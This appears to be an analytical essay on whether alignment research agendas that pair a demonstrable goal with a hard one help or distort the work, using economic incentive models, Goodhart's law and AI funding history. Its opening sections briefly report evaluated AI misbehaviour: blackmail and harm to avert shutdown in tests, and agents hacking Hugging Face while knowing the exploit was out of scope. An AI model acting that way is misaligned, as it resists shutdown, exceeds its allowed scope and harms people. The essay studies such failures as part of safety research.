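# Hedged research agendas: does pairing a demonstrable goal with a hard one help or distort work on AI alignment?

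## What a hedged research agenda is and what would count as help or harm

A hedged research agenda is a research plan that pairs a demonstrable goal with a hard one. Researchers can reach the demonstrable goal, and show outsiders that they have, within the life of a grant or programme. The hard goal is a scientific aim for which no reliable method or timetable exists. A group that wants to understand why neural networks produce the outputs they do might promise its funder that within two years it will build a tool that finds one known kind of fault. "Hedged research agenda" is not an established term in the literature, but the arrangement is about as old as public funding for artificial intelligence.

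Several prominent plans for AI alignment pair a demonstrable goal with a hard one. Their defenders expect the demonstrable work to bring money, feedback and tools to the hard problems, while critics expect it to absorb the people and money those problems need. Both could be right about different agendas, and they disagree partly because it is unclear what the demonstrable goal is supposed to do.

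### Why progress on alignment is hard to measure

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to accomplish the task in front of it, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions conflict or its surroundings are unfamiliar. He is referring to value alignment when he talks about the long term.

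Researchers can already measure some of this. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) describes his team's best metric at the AI company Anthropic, though he calls it very imperfect. One model tries to draw out bad behaviour from the model under test by placing it in a tempting scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming someone. Another model then judges the transcript. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on this metric between May and November 2025, and simple additions to the training data reduced one notorious family of failures, which included blackmail, to essentially zero. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes the same trend across several measures but concludes that the improvement is too small for the rising stakes.

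The systems of most concern, however, do not exist yet. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) contrast alignment with ordinary capabilities work, where a team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment team would want to know whether a very capable model misbehaves when it has a real chance to do serious harm, but nobody can safely run that test. The team therefore uses a proxy, a measurable substitute for a goal that can't be measured directly, such as an honesty test or an experiment on a weaker model. Someone must then judge what the proxy result implies about the real goal, and human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong. In most sciences later results expose such mistakes, but in alignment a mistake might not come to light until a dangerous system is deployed.

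Success on today's models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hubinger (2025) points out in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that human reviewers can still read what these models do and recognise a failure, and the misaligned models seen so far tend to reveal their bad intentions in their visible reasoning. He worries most about a threat that would come from heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which reward gathering resources and influence. In late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun such training.

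All of this depends on how a model generalises, that is, how it will act in situations unlike those in its training. Pachocki gives an example from 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that one agent noted that the exploit was outside its intended scope and added, "peers doing it. We should continue". Pachocki thinks a satisfactory theory of generalisation is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) starts from a similar gap, the lack of a general theory linking the objective that developers optimise to the one they care about.

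Not everyone accepts that the hard part is so separate. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an early 2026 news report in Transformer, quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that progress has been smooth and that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, so developers can fail many times and learn from it. If he is right, the hard goal can be broken into a long series of demonstrable ones, and hedging does very little harm. His argument depends on failures staying visible and recoverable as models pass human ability, which improvement on current models does not establish.

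Großmann raises the opposite objection. He argues that alignment has no fixed target and nobody will solve it once and for all, because human values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI. If he is right, the hard goal would remain as a continuing task. Funders would also have no final solution to look for, which might make them favor even more strongly whatever a laboratory can show them.

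### Four claims for the demonstrable goal

Someone who defends a demonstrable goal may be making any of four claims about it, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The demonstrable goal may be a stepping stone, meaning that the hard goal depends on its result. Leike's plan is an example: build a model that does alignment research as well as people do and deserves their trust, then have it work out how to align superintelligence. Supporting a stepping-stone claim requires showing that later work uses the result and that the remaining steps are feasible. The evidence so far is partial. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI agents on ten failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, but warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Hubinger supports the plan but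 argues that people must still work on the hard parts, because otherwise nobody will know what the automated researcher is for or be able to tell how well it is doing.

The demonstrable goal may be a test of progress towards the hard one. Bowkis and colleagues propose tasks that an expert can check and a non-expert cannot. Non-experts supervise an AI system with the help of an oversight method, and experts then mark the outcome. This is a rehearsal for supervising systems that are beyond any expert. Such a test needs evidence that its results track progress on the hard goal, and there is some risk of circular reasoning, because nobody can measure that progress directly to compare it with the results. Checks at intermediate levels of difficulty reduce this problem but do not remove it.

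The demonstrable goal may help by attracting funding for the hard one. Hubinger recommends building "model organisms", models with a deliberate fault that researchers can study, partly because they produce evidence that the hard problems are real and so help persuade others to invest. The test is whether budgets show that the demonstration brought in money, and how much of that money reached the hard goal. A demonstration could pass this test even if it produced no scientific insight.

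The demonstrable goal may instead be a fallback, worth having if the hard goal fails. In 1965 researchers at Stanford began DENDRAL, a program meant to explore how a machine might reason scientifically, using organic chemistry as the domain. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American support for computing, reports that after almost ten years DENDRAL rivalled expert chemists at working out the structure of certain classes of compound. That was valuable whether or not anyone ever mechanised scientific reasoning. Judging a fallback requires evidence of its worth to users and its cost. A fallback can make an agenda a good investment overall even if the pairing has slowed progress on the hard goal.

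One of these claims can hold for a project while another fails. In the late 1960s the Stanford Research Institute committed itself to a robot called Shakey, which required basic research in planning, language and machine vision. Some of the resulting methods, including the STRIPS planning system, have lasted. But the funder's expectations changed, the institute's AI programme drew substantial criticism, and Shakey did rather badly as a way to fund further research.

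### Goodhart's law

A test of progress can stop working because people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, drawn from work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional case, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so a basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players who are not as good as it hoped. In the extremal case, hard optimisation leads into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. In the causal case, the proxy and the goal used to move together, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. In the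 adversarial case, somebody games the proxy. The extremal case is perhaps the most troubling for alignment, because a method that works on present models also has to work on models outside the range in which anyone has tried it.

The amount of damage depends on the measure's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They ask what happens to G when someone keeps only the fraction α of options that score highest on M. Let ρ be the correlation between M and G over all options, and let ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), the size of the discrepancy relative to the variation in the goal.

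- If G and ξ both follow normal distributions, the correlation among the top scorers fades very slowly, and M remains a useful guide roughly as long as α stays above exp(−1/(2ε²)).
- If ξ has a thicker tail than G, so that enormous errors turn up now and then, M can mislead once α falls to about ε. The correlation may even turn negative, in which case pushing M higher harms the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of the law, as opposed to a weak form in which further optimisation is merely useless.

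Even with a proxy as good as ρ = 0.99, the narrowest advisable choice under the thick-tailed rule is the top 14 per cent. The rule for normal errors allows a choice as narrow as one in fifty billion. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a "benign" case, in which the proxy loses its information but the goal still reaches its maximum. Citing Goodhart's law is therefore not enough to show that a demonstrable goal will mislead. That also requires knowing how large the gaps between measure and goal can get, which nobody knows for alignment. The same question arises in interpretability, research into what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs, where proxy tasks are common.

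### The DARPA model

One way to run a hedged agenda is through a DARPA-style programme, named after the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, at times ARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. Such a programme is time-limited, and its manager sets targets, picks teams and can stop or redirect them. The manager often uses milestones, which are dated targets on which further funding or approval depends. DARPA did not always fund AI this way. Its computing office opened in 1962 and concentrated its AI money on a few centres. According to the National Research Council, the leading researchers there could regard their work for a decade or more as essentially free of immediate applications. Oversight began to tighten in 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" military use.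 The office's new director, Lawrence Roberts, later set up a formal AI programme with its own subprogrammes and reporting. Funding for the main universities hardly fell, but demand grew for interim reports and tangible results. Because DARPA has used both patient funding and milestones, anyone citing its record needs to specify which approach they mean.

### How pairing could help or harm

Pairing counts as help if it leaves the hard goal further along than it would otherwise be. One way it can do this is by keeping the hard goal funded. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of DARPA's computing office, justified AI as a key to advanced command-and-control systems, and on that basis he supported theorem proving, language processing and pattern recognition. Project MAC, a scheme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that let many users share one computer, spent roughly a third of its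 $2.3 million annual budget on AI work that had few specific objectives.

A demonstrable goal can also help by giving researchers feedback that can show them when they are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues note that physicists believed for decades in the ether, a supposed medium for light, until experiment and then relativity forced them to drop it. They add that self-correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Model organisms provide this kind of feedback because researchers built the fault in themselves, so they can tell whether a fix has worked.

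Pairing can also supply shared tools and skills. AI researchers in the 1950s found existing programming techniques awkward for logical formulas and proofs, so John McCarthy developed the language LISP to handle them. LISP later influenced languages with little connection to AI, such as Java. In this example, work on the hard problem benefited other areas, whereas a hedged agenda needs its demonstrable work to provide some benefit to the hard goal.

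The most obvious harm is diverted effort, or crowding out, in which work on the hard goal falls because of the rewards or resources attached to the demonstrable one. This is easier to allege than to prove, because slow progress may only mean that the goal is hard, not that it was neglected. For example, Leike reports that Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems that people cannot easily check, made little headway even though it concentrated on difficult tasks without clear criteria for a good part of 2025.

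Goal displacement, in which people come to treat the demonstrable goal as the purpose of the work, can happen without any change in budgets. In the 1980s, companies bought "expert systems", commercial descendants of DENDRAL. The National Research Council counts the name among the biggest problems with these systems, because it implied a level of capability they did not always have. Some users switched to "knowledge-based systems", which described the technology instead of the goal. A laboratory that treated a good audit score as proof of alignment would be making a similar mistake.

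The remaining harm is selection. If jobs and grants favour people who prefer work with visible results, they will fill the field and in time choose its problems. Most of AI's founders went on asking basic questions about intelligence while some of their students turned to practical applications, and funding was also shifting toward applications. It is hard to tell from the history whether the money changed researchers' minds or only changed who stayed. The same doubt applies to the complaint that alignment researchers search under the streetlight, meaning that they work on what is easy to study.

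### The missing comparison

Each of these effects is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the demonstrable goal, which can't be observed. Suppose a laboratory assigns six of its ten people to a demonstrable goal and four to a hard one. If the funder would otherwise have paid for only three researchers, all working on the hard goal, then the hard goal has gained one. If the funder would have paid for all ten to work on it anyway, it has lost six. A critic who counts six people lost is assuming the second case, but the laboratory looks the same in both. Headcount also leaves out whatever the four learned from the six.

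Historical records sometimes suggest what would have happened otherwise. Before DARPA's money arrived, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky ran their AI project at MIT with a room, two programmers, a secretary, a keypunch machine and some graduate students. IBM, an early supporter of AI, had lost enthusiasm, and an internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for the field. Allen Newell, another founder of AI, later said that nothing like the DARPA effort had been in "our wildest imaginings". Without a military justification, early AI would probably have stayed small for some time.

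It is harder to guess how alignment work would have gone without the pairing. Pachocki observes that concrete progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI, and that training on human feedback was key to the early AI assistants. Companies might well have done that work for commercial reasons, even without a hard goal. The more of it they would have done anyway, the less the pairing is responsible for either the benefits or any diverted effort.

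Researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise, but they have several substitutes. In an economic model, they assume it. In a laboratory experiment, they create it, though only for tasks far smaller than a scientific field. Studies of grant schemes compare similar scientists who worked under different rules. A historian of a single programme has to argue for what would have happened, based on what the participants had before they were funded and what other funders were willing to do.

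## Models of divided effort between a measurable goal and an unmeasurable one

Economists have a standard model of diverted effort, in which a worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built it partly to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers by their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking, so a teacher who wants the bonus has a reason to neglect both. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

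The funder of a hedged agenda is in much the same position as the school. It can check whether a laboratory delivered the promised tool, but not how much serious work went into the harder problem.

### The multitask model

The worker in the model chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost that rises more and more steeply with effort. The employer receives the benefit but sees only noisy signals of effort, and for some tasks no signal at all. Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. Because the worker dislikes risk, pay that depends on a noisy measure has to include some compensation for that risk. The best contract maximises the joint surplus, which is the employer's benefit minus the worker's cost of effort and the cost of the risk.

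Holmström and Milgrom also assume that people like working up to a point. Someone on a fixed wage will therefore do a certain amount of work and divide it between tasks however the employer prefers. This assumption changes little in a model with one task, but the case for fixed wages in their model with several tasks depends on it.

The effect of a bonus for the measured task on the unmeasured one depends on whether the two are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if doing more of one makes further work on the other harder, for example because both come out of the same working week, and complements if it makes the other easier. When the tasks are substitutes, a higher rate for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. Since the employer can't pay for the unmeasured task directly, the only way to encourage it through pay is to lower the rate for the measured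 one. When the tasks are complements, the employer should set a higher rate for the measured task than if it were the only task.

In the extreme case, a worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between the tasks. Any bonus tied to the measured task then leads the worker to spend every hour on it. Holmström and Milgrom apply this to home renovation, where the owner can easily measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract contains no bonus for finishing on time, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. A funder copying this contract has to believe that researchers would work on the hard goal for a flat salary. That is plausible for scientists who chose the problem themselves, but less so for a laboratory that took it on to win the grant.

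In this result, tasks count as complements only if doing one makes the other easier for the worker. It is not enough for their outputs to be more valuable together. Suppose a team with a hedged agenda builds a tool for finding faults in neural networks, and the tool would be very useful to anyone pursuing the hard goal. The team's own members may still do less work on that goal, because building the tool took up their year. Someone who defends the tool as a stepping stone could therefore misjudge how the grant affects the team's work, even if they are right about the tool's scientific value.

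Besides setting pay, an employer can make a task more attractive by removing the alternatives to it. Holmström and Milgrom find that restrictions on other activities should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure. By this reasoning, a laboratory that pays flat salaries for hard research might forbid the same people to take on product work.

### A worked illustration

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the interaction. A researcher divides effort between demonstrable work, a, and hard work, h, to maximise

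w·a + m·h − a²/2 − h²/2 − k·a·h

Here w is the reward for each unit of demonstrable work, and m is the researcher's own motivation to pursue the hard goal, which nobody pays for. The squared terms make each kind of work more tiring the more of it the researcher does. The last term is the interaction between the two tasks, which are substitutes if k is positive and complements if k is negative (k must lie between −1 and 1).

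The researcher stops adding effort to each task when another unit would cost as much as it brings in. This gives a = w − kh and h = m − ka, and combining the two gives

h = (m − kw)/(1 − k²)

as long as neither kind of effort falls to zero. With m = 1, the results are:

| Reward w | a, tasks compete (k = 0.5) | h, tasks compete (k = 0.5) | a, tasks assist (k = −0.5) | h, tasks assist (k = −0.5) |
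|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When the tasks compete, a reward w below 0.5 has no effect because it is too small to make demonstrable work worth starting. Above 0.5, each extra unit of reward reduces hard work by two-thirds of a unit, until none remains at w = 2. At w = 1, the researcher's total effort is a third higher than with no reward but hard work is a third lower, so the laboratory would look busier and have more to show while doing less of the hard work. When the tasks assist each other, raising the reward from 0 to 1 increases hard work from 1.33 to 2.

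The best reward for the funder to offer also depends strongly on k. If the funder can measure demonstrable work without error, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for this reward reduces to the value of a unit of demonstrable work minus k times the value of a unit of hard work. Suppose these values are 1 and 2. The best reward is then zero if k = 0.5 and 2 if k = −0.5, which is twice what the demonstrable work is worth by itself. The formula also implies that if the tasks compete and the hard goal becomes more important without becoming easier to measure, the funder should pay less for demonstrations. Public pressure to show results probably pushes funders to pay more for them.

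### Adding the chance of survival

The models so far assume that the researcher's job is secure. A defender of hedging would object that a laboratory with no results to show may lose its grant, and then it does no work on the hard goal. Funding rules also create incentives. *Incentives in Basic Research* analyses how the timing of awards and the practice of rewarding past effort change what scientists do.

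To include survival in the illustration, suppose the funder renews a grant with probability 0.3 if there has been no demonstration and 0.8 if there has. The tasks compete, with k = 0.5. In each funded period, the researcher does 1 unit of hard work without a demonstration and 0.67 units with one, at w = 1. Over two periods, the expected total of hard work is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 units without a demonstration and 0.67 × (1 + 0.8) = 1.2 units with one.

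| Horizon | Expected hard work without a demonstration | Expected hard work with one |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Three periods | 1.39 | 1.63 |
| No time limit | 1.43 | 3.33 |

Producing a demonstration immediately reduces the period's work on the hard goal by a third, while the gain in the chance of funding comes later and compounds. A group without demonstrations has a 9 per cent chance of still being funded in the third period, against 64 per cent for a group with them. If the hard goal needs three periods of continuous work by the same people, that difference may matter more than the totals.

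People in alignment disagree about the horizon, so they can disagree about whether to hedge even if they agree about everything else, including how much work on the hard goal a demonstration displaces. On these numbers, someone who expects dangerously capable systems within two grant periods should tell researchers to skip the demonstration and risk losing the grant, while someone who expects the work to continue for decades should tell them to hedge.

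The advantage of hedging also depends on the funder's patience. If the funder would renew 70 per cent of grants without any demonstration, the advantage disappears even with no time limit, because both totals come to 3.33. Continued funding doesn't help the hard goal if rewards have completely displaced work on it. At w = 2, the laboratory may keep its funding indefinitely, but it contributes nothing to the hard goal in any period.

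When progress on each task helps with the other, the rewarded researcher does more work on the hard goal over any horizon. That researcher already does more in the first period, and a better chance of renewal increases the difference.

Requiring only a small demonstration can resolve the conflict. The figures above assume that the funder rewards every unit of demonstrable work. Suppose instead that the funder sets a pass mark of 0.3 units and pays nothing for exceeding it. A researcher who stops at the mark will do 0.85 units of work on the hard goal per period, which comes to 1.53 over two periods, compared with 1.3 without a demonstration. In this example, any demonstration that takes less than about 0.56 units of effort is worth doing even over the short horizon. A small demonstration that satisfies the funder is much better for the hard goal than an impressive one, at least until rival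 laboratories begin to compete on impressiveness and the pass mark rises.

### What the model leaves out

The illustration holds m, the researcher's own motivation, fixed, but a reward might change it. If working for demonstrations lowers m from 1 to 0.75, work on the hard goal at w = 1 falls from 0.67 to 0.33 per period. Hedging then does worse than its alternative over three periods (0.81 against 1.39) and only slightly better with no time limit (1.67 against 1.43). Motivation could also rise, since people who go years without a visible result tend to get discouraged. An increase to 1.25 would bring work on the hard goal back to 1, so the demonstration would not reduce it. The model does not establish whether motivation is more likely to rise or fall.

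The multitask model also assumes that the same people stay in the job. In *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, De Philippis (2021) used a natural experiment at a university that strengthened its incentives for research. Professors moved effort from teaching to research, as the model predicts. But the tighter requirements also led weaker researchers to leave, and they tended to be weaker teachers too, so the average effect on teaching was ambiguous. Their departure helped teaching because research and teaching ability tended to go together. In alignment, if people who are good at demonstrations are often poor at the hard problems, rewarding demonstrations could drive out those better at the hard problems, adding to the loss from shifted effort.

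Restricting researchers' outside activities may also make recruitment harder. Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, argues that rigid rules suit routine production but limit experiments and put off innovative people. A laboratory that used such rules to protect time for the hard goal could therefore lose the researchers it most wanted to other employers.

The model also treats failure too simply. In the illustration, work on the hard goal adds up steadily, whereas a researcher on a hard problem may work for years with no result and not know why. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models an agent who can pursue existing approaches or spend resources to think of new ones. A lack of success could mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is difficult, and the best policy is to alternate between trying new ideas and returning to abandoned ones. When an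 investor pays the agent with a share of the eventual success, the agent stays too long with each approach and tries too few. Counting hours spent on the hard goal would miss this distortion. The best contracts in Wu's model sometimes counter it by tolerating early failure.

An outside funder can observe even less. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, adapt a contracting model to a case in which the funder can observe neither effort nor risk. If a project fails, the funder can't tell whether the researcher was bold or lazy. Pay that depends on success encourages researchers to work hard, but also to choose safe projects. A hedged agenda might have this problem within its hard half, where a cautious researcher could pick whichever version of the hard goal seems most likely to produce a result.

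These models leave out the problem that matters most for alignment, which is recognizing whether work on the hard goal has succeeded. Holmström and Milgrom allow for benefits that the employer never observes, but the employer still has to know how effort turns into benefit to set the right rate. In Wu's model, everyone knows a breakthrough when it arrives. Hellmann and Thiele's *Incentives and Innovation* (2011) studies employees who choose between measured standard tasks and innovations that fall outside the firm's measures. When an innovation is useful mainly to that firm, the firm weakens its rewards for standard work to encourage innovation, but still gets too little of it. Even this result assumes that the two sides can bargain over the innovation once it exists, so they must be able to tell roughly what it is worth.

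Alignment researchers may not be able to tell which of their work serves the hard goal. Someone whose method passes every available test and later fails might sincerely have counted every hour spent on it as work on that goal. In that case, h in the illustration partly measures what people believe they are doing. Weakening the reward for demonstrations would free their time without ensuring that they used it well, and would remove some of the feedback that might have corrected them.

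### Separate teams

An obvious response to competing tasks is to give them to different people. In Holmström and Milgrom's model of two identical workers and many small tasks, no task should be shared. One worker should take the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses and a heavier workload, while the other takes the rest, with weak bonuses and a lighter workload. The strong bonuses do no harm because the person who receives them has no unmeasured duties to neglect. DARPA had already tried something like this in the 1980s with two autonomous vehicles, one for demonstrations and one for research.

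Holmström extends the reasoning to whole organisations. If a person has both routine and very uncertain projects and the employer sees only their combined output, the employer has to offer a weaker bonus for all of the work because the uncertain projects add noise. Giving the routine and uncertain projects to different people lets the employer offer a strong bonus to at least one of them. He uses this to explain why large firms, which exist mainly to produce and sell established products, might be poor places for highly innovative research.

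*Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* provides experimental support. Subjects faced two tasks where effort on one lowered the chance of success on the other. Both tasks received effort significantly less often when one person held both than when two people held one each. This conflict is stronger than competition for time. An alignment team would face it if the same employee had to show that a model was ready for release and also search for reasons why it wasn't. Giving those two jobs to different people seems clearly right.

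The case for separating the tasks is weaker when they only compete for a researcher's time. In the illustration, with k = 0.5 and w = 1, two specialists produce 1 unit of hard work and 1 of demonstrable work, while two researchers who each do some of both produce 1.33 of each. The mixed pair does better because the example assumes that each kind of work becomes more tiring the more of it one person does. Specialists produce more hard work only once the reward w rises above 1.25. At w = 2 the mixed pair does no hard work, while the specialist assigned to it still does 1 unit. Separation loses much more output when the tasks assist each other. At w = 1 the mixed pair then produces 4 units of each kind of work, and the specialists still produce 1. Holmström and Milgrom's model of job design rules out these cases by assuming that only total effort counts, and they acknowledge that it exaggerates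 how freely an employer can group tasks.

Separating the teams also puts the hedge at risk. If the funder renews both teams based on the demonstration, the renewal probability is 0.8, and the specialist on the hard goal can expect to do 5 units of work with no time limit. If the funder judges each team on its own results, the specialist's renewal probability is 0.3 and the expected work falls to 1.43 units. Once the accounts are separate, a new programme manager under pressure to cut costs can see which team has produced nothing. Anyone proposing separate teams should therefore say what will bind the funder to keep paying for both.

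Using specialists may also cost more in pay. *Optimal Task Assignments* (Balmaceda, 2016) considers workers whom an employer can reward for success but can't fine for failure, so good incentives require paying them more than enough to compensate for their effort. This extra pay is never smaller for specialists than for people who do several tasks, because a person with several tasks risks losing a single bonus by neglecting any of them, whereas each specialist needs a bonus. But the saving depends on an overall measure that reflects every task, and a hedged agenda has no such measure for its hard half.

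The best evidence from research organisations comes from the drug industry. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2004), in *Balancing Incentives in Pharmaceutical Research*, studied nine firms using interviews and internal records on individual research programmes from 1975 to 1990. Some firms had tried separate groups for basic research. According to the interviews, these groups tended to turn into "ivory towers" that published many papers and contributed little to finding drugs. Most firms instead relied on small teams, typically four to seven scientists with doctorates, responsible for both keeping up with their disciplines and producing promising compounds.

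These firms had found a way to partly measure the harder task. Until the late 1970s, they could count patented compounds but had little means of judging deeper research, much of which was unwritten knowledge about animal tests and medicinal chemistry. Most paid fixed salaries and offered few strong incentives, as the multitask model predicts. Drug discovery then shifted towards biochemistry and other fields with an active scientific literature. Managers still couldn't evaluate basic research themselves, but they could promote people based on their publications and reputation among outside scientists.

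Cockburn and colleagues found that firms which rewarded basic research more strongly, by giving outside reputation more weight in promotions, also rewarded applied success more strongly. A research programme with more patents than expected received about $180,000 more in additional budget than one with fewer at firms where reputation counted for little, and over $350,000 more at firms where it counted for a lot. This fits the idea that an employer can safely strengthen the reward for one task once it can also reward the other. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers only nine firms, and it shows which incentives managers chose, not whether basic research advanced faster as a result.

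A funder of alignment research could likewise leave both goals with one team and ask outside experts to judge progress on the hard one. This would depend on the experts being able to recognise progress. A drug company eventually learns whether a compound works in patients, though this can take ten to fifteen years. Alignment may offer no such check before deployment, so Bowkis and colleagues' warning about systematic errors in human judgement applies to outside experts too.

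## Models of milestones, early failure and which part to attempt first

A funder has to decide how much to reward demonstrable work, when to ask for results, and what to do if there are none. Ending a grant when a team misses a milestone limits the money lost on hopeless projects, and it also affects which methods researchers dare to try.

### Choosing between a known method and an untried one

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who chooses between two methods in each of two periods. The first method has a known success rate, while the second is untried and initially looks worse. If the worker tries the second method and succeeds, that is evidence that it is the better one. If it fails, the worker can return to the first method. Manso calls trying the second method first, then keeping or dropping it based on the result, exploration. He calls using the known method in both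 periods exploitation.

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time. The untried method succeeds either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, and the researcher gives the higher rate a 38 per cent chance of being the true one. The untried method's expected success rate in the first period is then 0.38 × 0.9 + 0.62 × 0.1 = 0.404. One success would raise the chance of the higher rate to 85 per cent and the expected success rate to 0.777. One failure would lower the expected success rate to 0.151, well below the known method's 0.5, so the researcher should switch to the known method.

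| Plan | Expected successes if funding continues after a failure | Expected successes if a first failure ends the funding |
|---|---|---|
| Known method in both periods | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.000 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.750 |
| Untried method first, switching after a failure | 0.404 + 0.404 × 0.777 + 0.596 × 0.5 = 1.016 | 0.404 + 0.404 × 0.777 = 0.718 |

With secure funding, the untried method is slightly better. If the researcher must pass a milestone in the first period, the known method is better. The milestone makes both plans worse, but it hurts the untried method more, because that method fails more often at first and the researcher then needs a second period to recover.

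This reversal depends on the short horizon. With three periods and secure funding, exploration yields 1.64 expected successes, compared with 1.5 for the known method. Even if any failure ends the funding, exploration yields more, 0.996 against 0.875, because a method that works nine times in ten is unlikely to miss later targets. A researcher who mainly wants to survive the first review would still choose the known method, which passes it 50 per cent of the time, while exploration passes it 40 per cent of the time.

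The funder in Manso's model cannot see which method the researcher uses, or whether the researcher is working at all, so it has to encourage exploration through what it pays for results. To see what the cheapest contract looks like, suppose that a period of real work costs the researcher 1 unit with either method, and that someone who only pretends to work succeeds a quarter of the time. Manso's formulas then give these payments:

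| First period | Second period | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 6.9 |
| Failure | Success | 4 |
| Success | Failure | 0 |
| Failure | Failure | 0 |

The contract pays 4 for a failure followed by a success but nothing for a success followed by a failure, because the known method is more likely to produce an early success. Two successes in a row are better evidence of exploration, since the untried method produces them 31 per cent of the time and the known one 25 per cent. This contract costs the funder about 3.4 units on average. Paying 4 for every success would also persuade the researcher to explore, but would cost about 4.1. If the untried method fails much more often at first and also takes more work, the cheapest contract can pay the researcher for failing in the first period. Economists have since tested Manso's prediction in laboratory experiments and on grant schemes.

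In Manso's model, ending a project can still be right, because the threat of dismissal discourages idleness as well as experiment. If idleness is the stronger temptation, the best policy is to dismiss people after a failure more readily than the funder would like at that point. If the stronger temptation is to stick with the known method, the best policy is to keep people on for longer than seems sensible after the failure.

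Either way, the funder has to make the promise in advance and keep it. After a failure, the funder may well prefer to spend the money elsewhere, and a researcher who foresees this will choose safe work from the start. In Manso's model, a series of one-period contracts works as well as a long contract for exploitation. For exploration, the series always costs more than a long contract, and under some conditions it cannot work at all. A laboratory whose funding is renewed annually therefore has a reason to avoid untried methods, even if its current programme manager is very tolerant of failure.

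Measurement itself helps in this model. A researcher who explores needs to know whether the first attempt worked to decide whether to switch, so a funder who can judge this better should tell the researcher. A hedged agenda could use its demonstrable goal this way, to show researchers whether an attempt worked without penalizing failure.

Keeping the two apart is difficult in practice. Manso writes that Bank of America set aside 25 branches for testing new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30 per cent. In the first year only 10 per cent of the tests failed. The team's leader said they were trying to sell themselves to the bank: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

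### Deadlines when only the researcher can see progress

The case for milestones is stronger when researchers might spend the money on something else. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) models a project that needs two breakthroughs in sequence. At any moment the researcher can work on the project or secretly divert the funds, for example to a pet topic the grant does not cover. The sponsor can see the second breakthrough, which completes the project, but only the researcher knows whether the first has happened.

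If a project needs only one breakthrough, a single deadline is enough to keep the researcher working. The sponsor pays a reward that shrinks over time and ends the project at the deadline. If the project needs two breakthroughs, this stops working near the deadline. Suppose each takes a year on average. A researcher who has made neither with six months left has a 9 per cent chance of making both in time, and with three months left, less than 3 per cent. Diverting a month's funds still benefits the researcher as much as before, so at some point the researcher gives up on the project and diverts the remaining money.

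Setting a milestone for the first breakthrough doesn't solve this, because the sponsor can't check it and a researcher threatened with dismissal would claim to have reached it. Green and Taylor find that the best contract guarantees funding up to a soft deadline, when the researcher reports on progress. A researcher who reports the first breakthrough gets a short, fixed period to finish. One who reports none goes on probation, during which the sponsor may cancel the project at random until the researcher reports success. Researchers who still need two breakthroughs have no reason to lie, because the short final period is of little use to them and probation offers a chance of more time. Those who have made the first also report truthfully, since they would rather have the guaranteed period than risk cancellation.

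Green and Taylor also find that the sponsor does better when the first stage is moderately harder than the second, since the best contract already allows more time for the first. A hedged agenda that starts with its easiest demonstration has the opposite order. They add that if nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, the project in effect has only one stage, and the sponsor loses the benefit of progress reports. A small reporting burden, such as paperwork, also helps the sponsor, because it discourages false claims and people who finish early avoid it.

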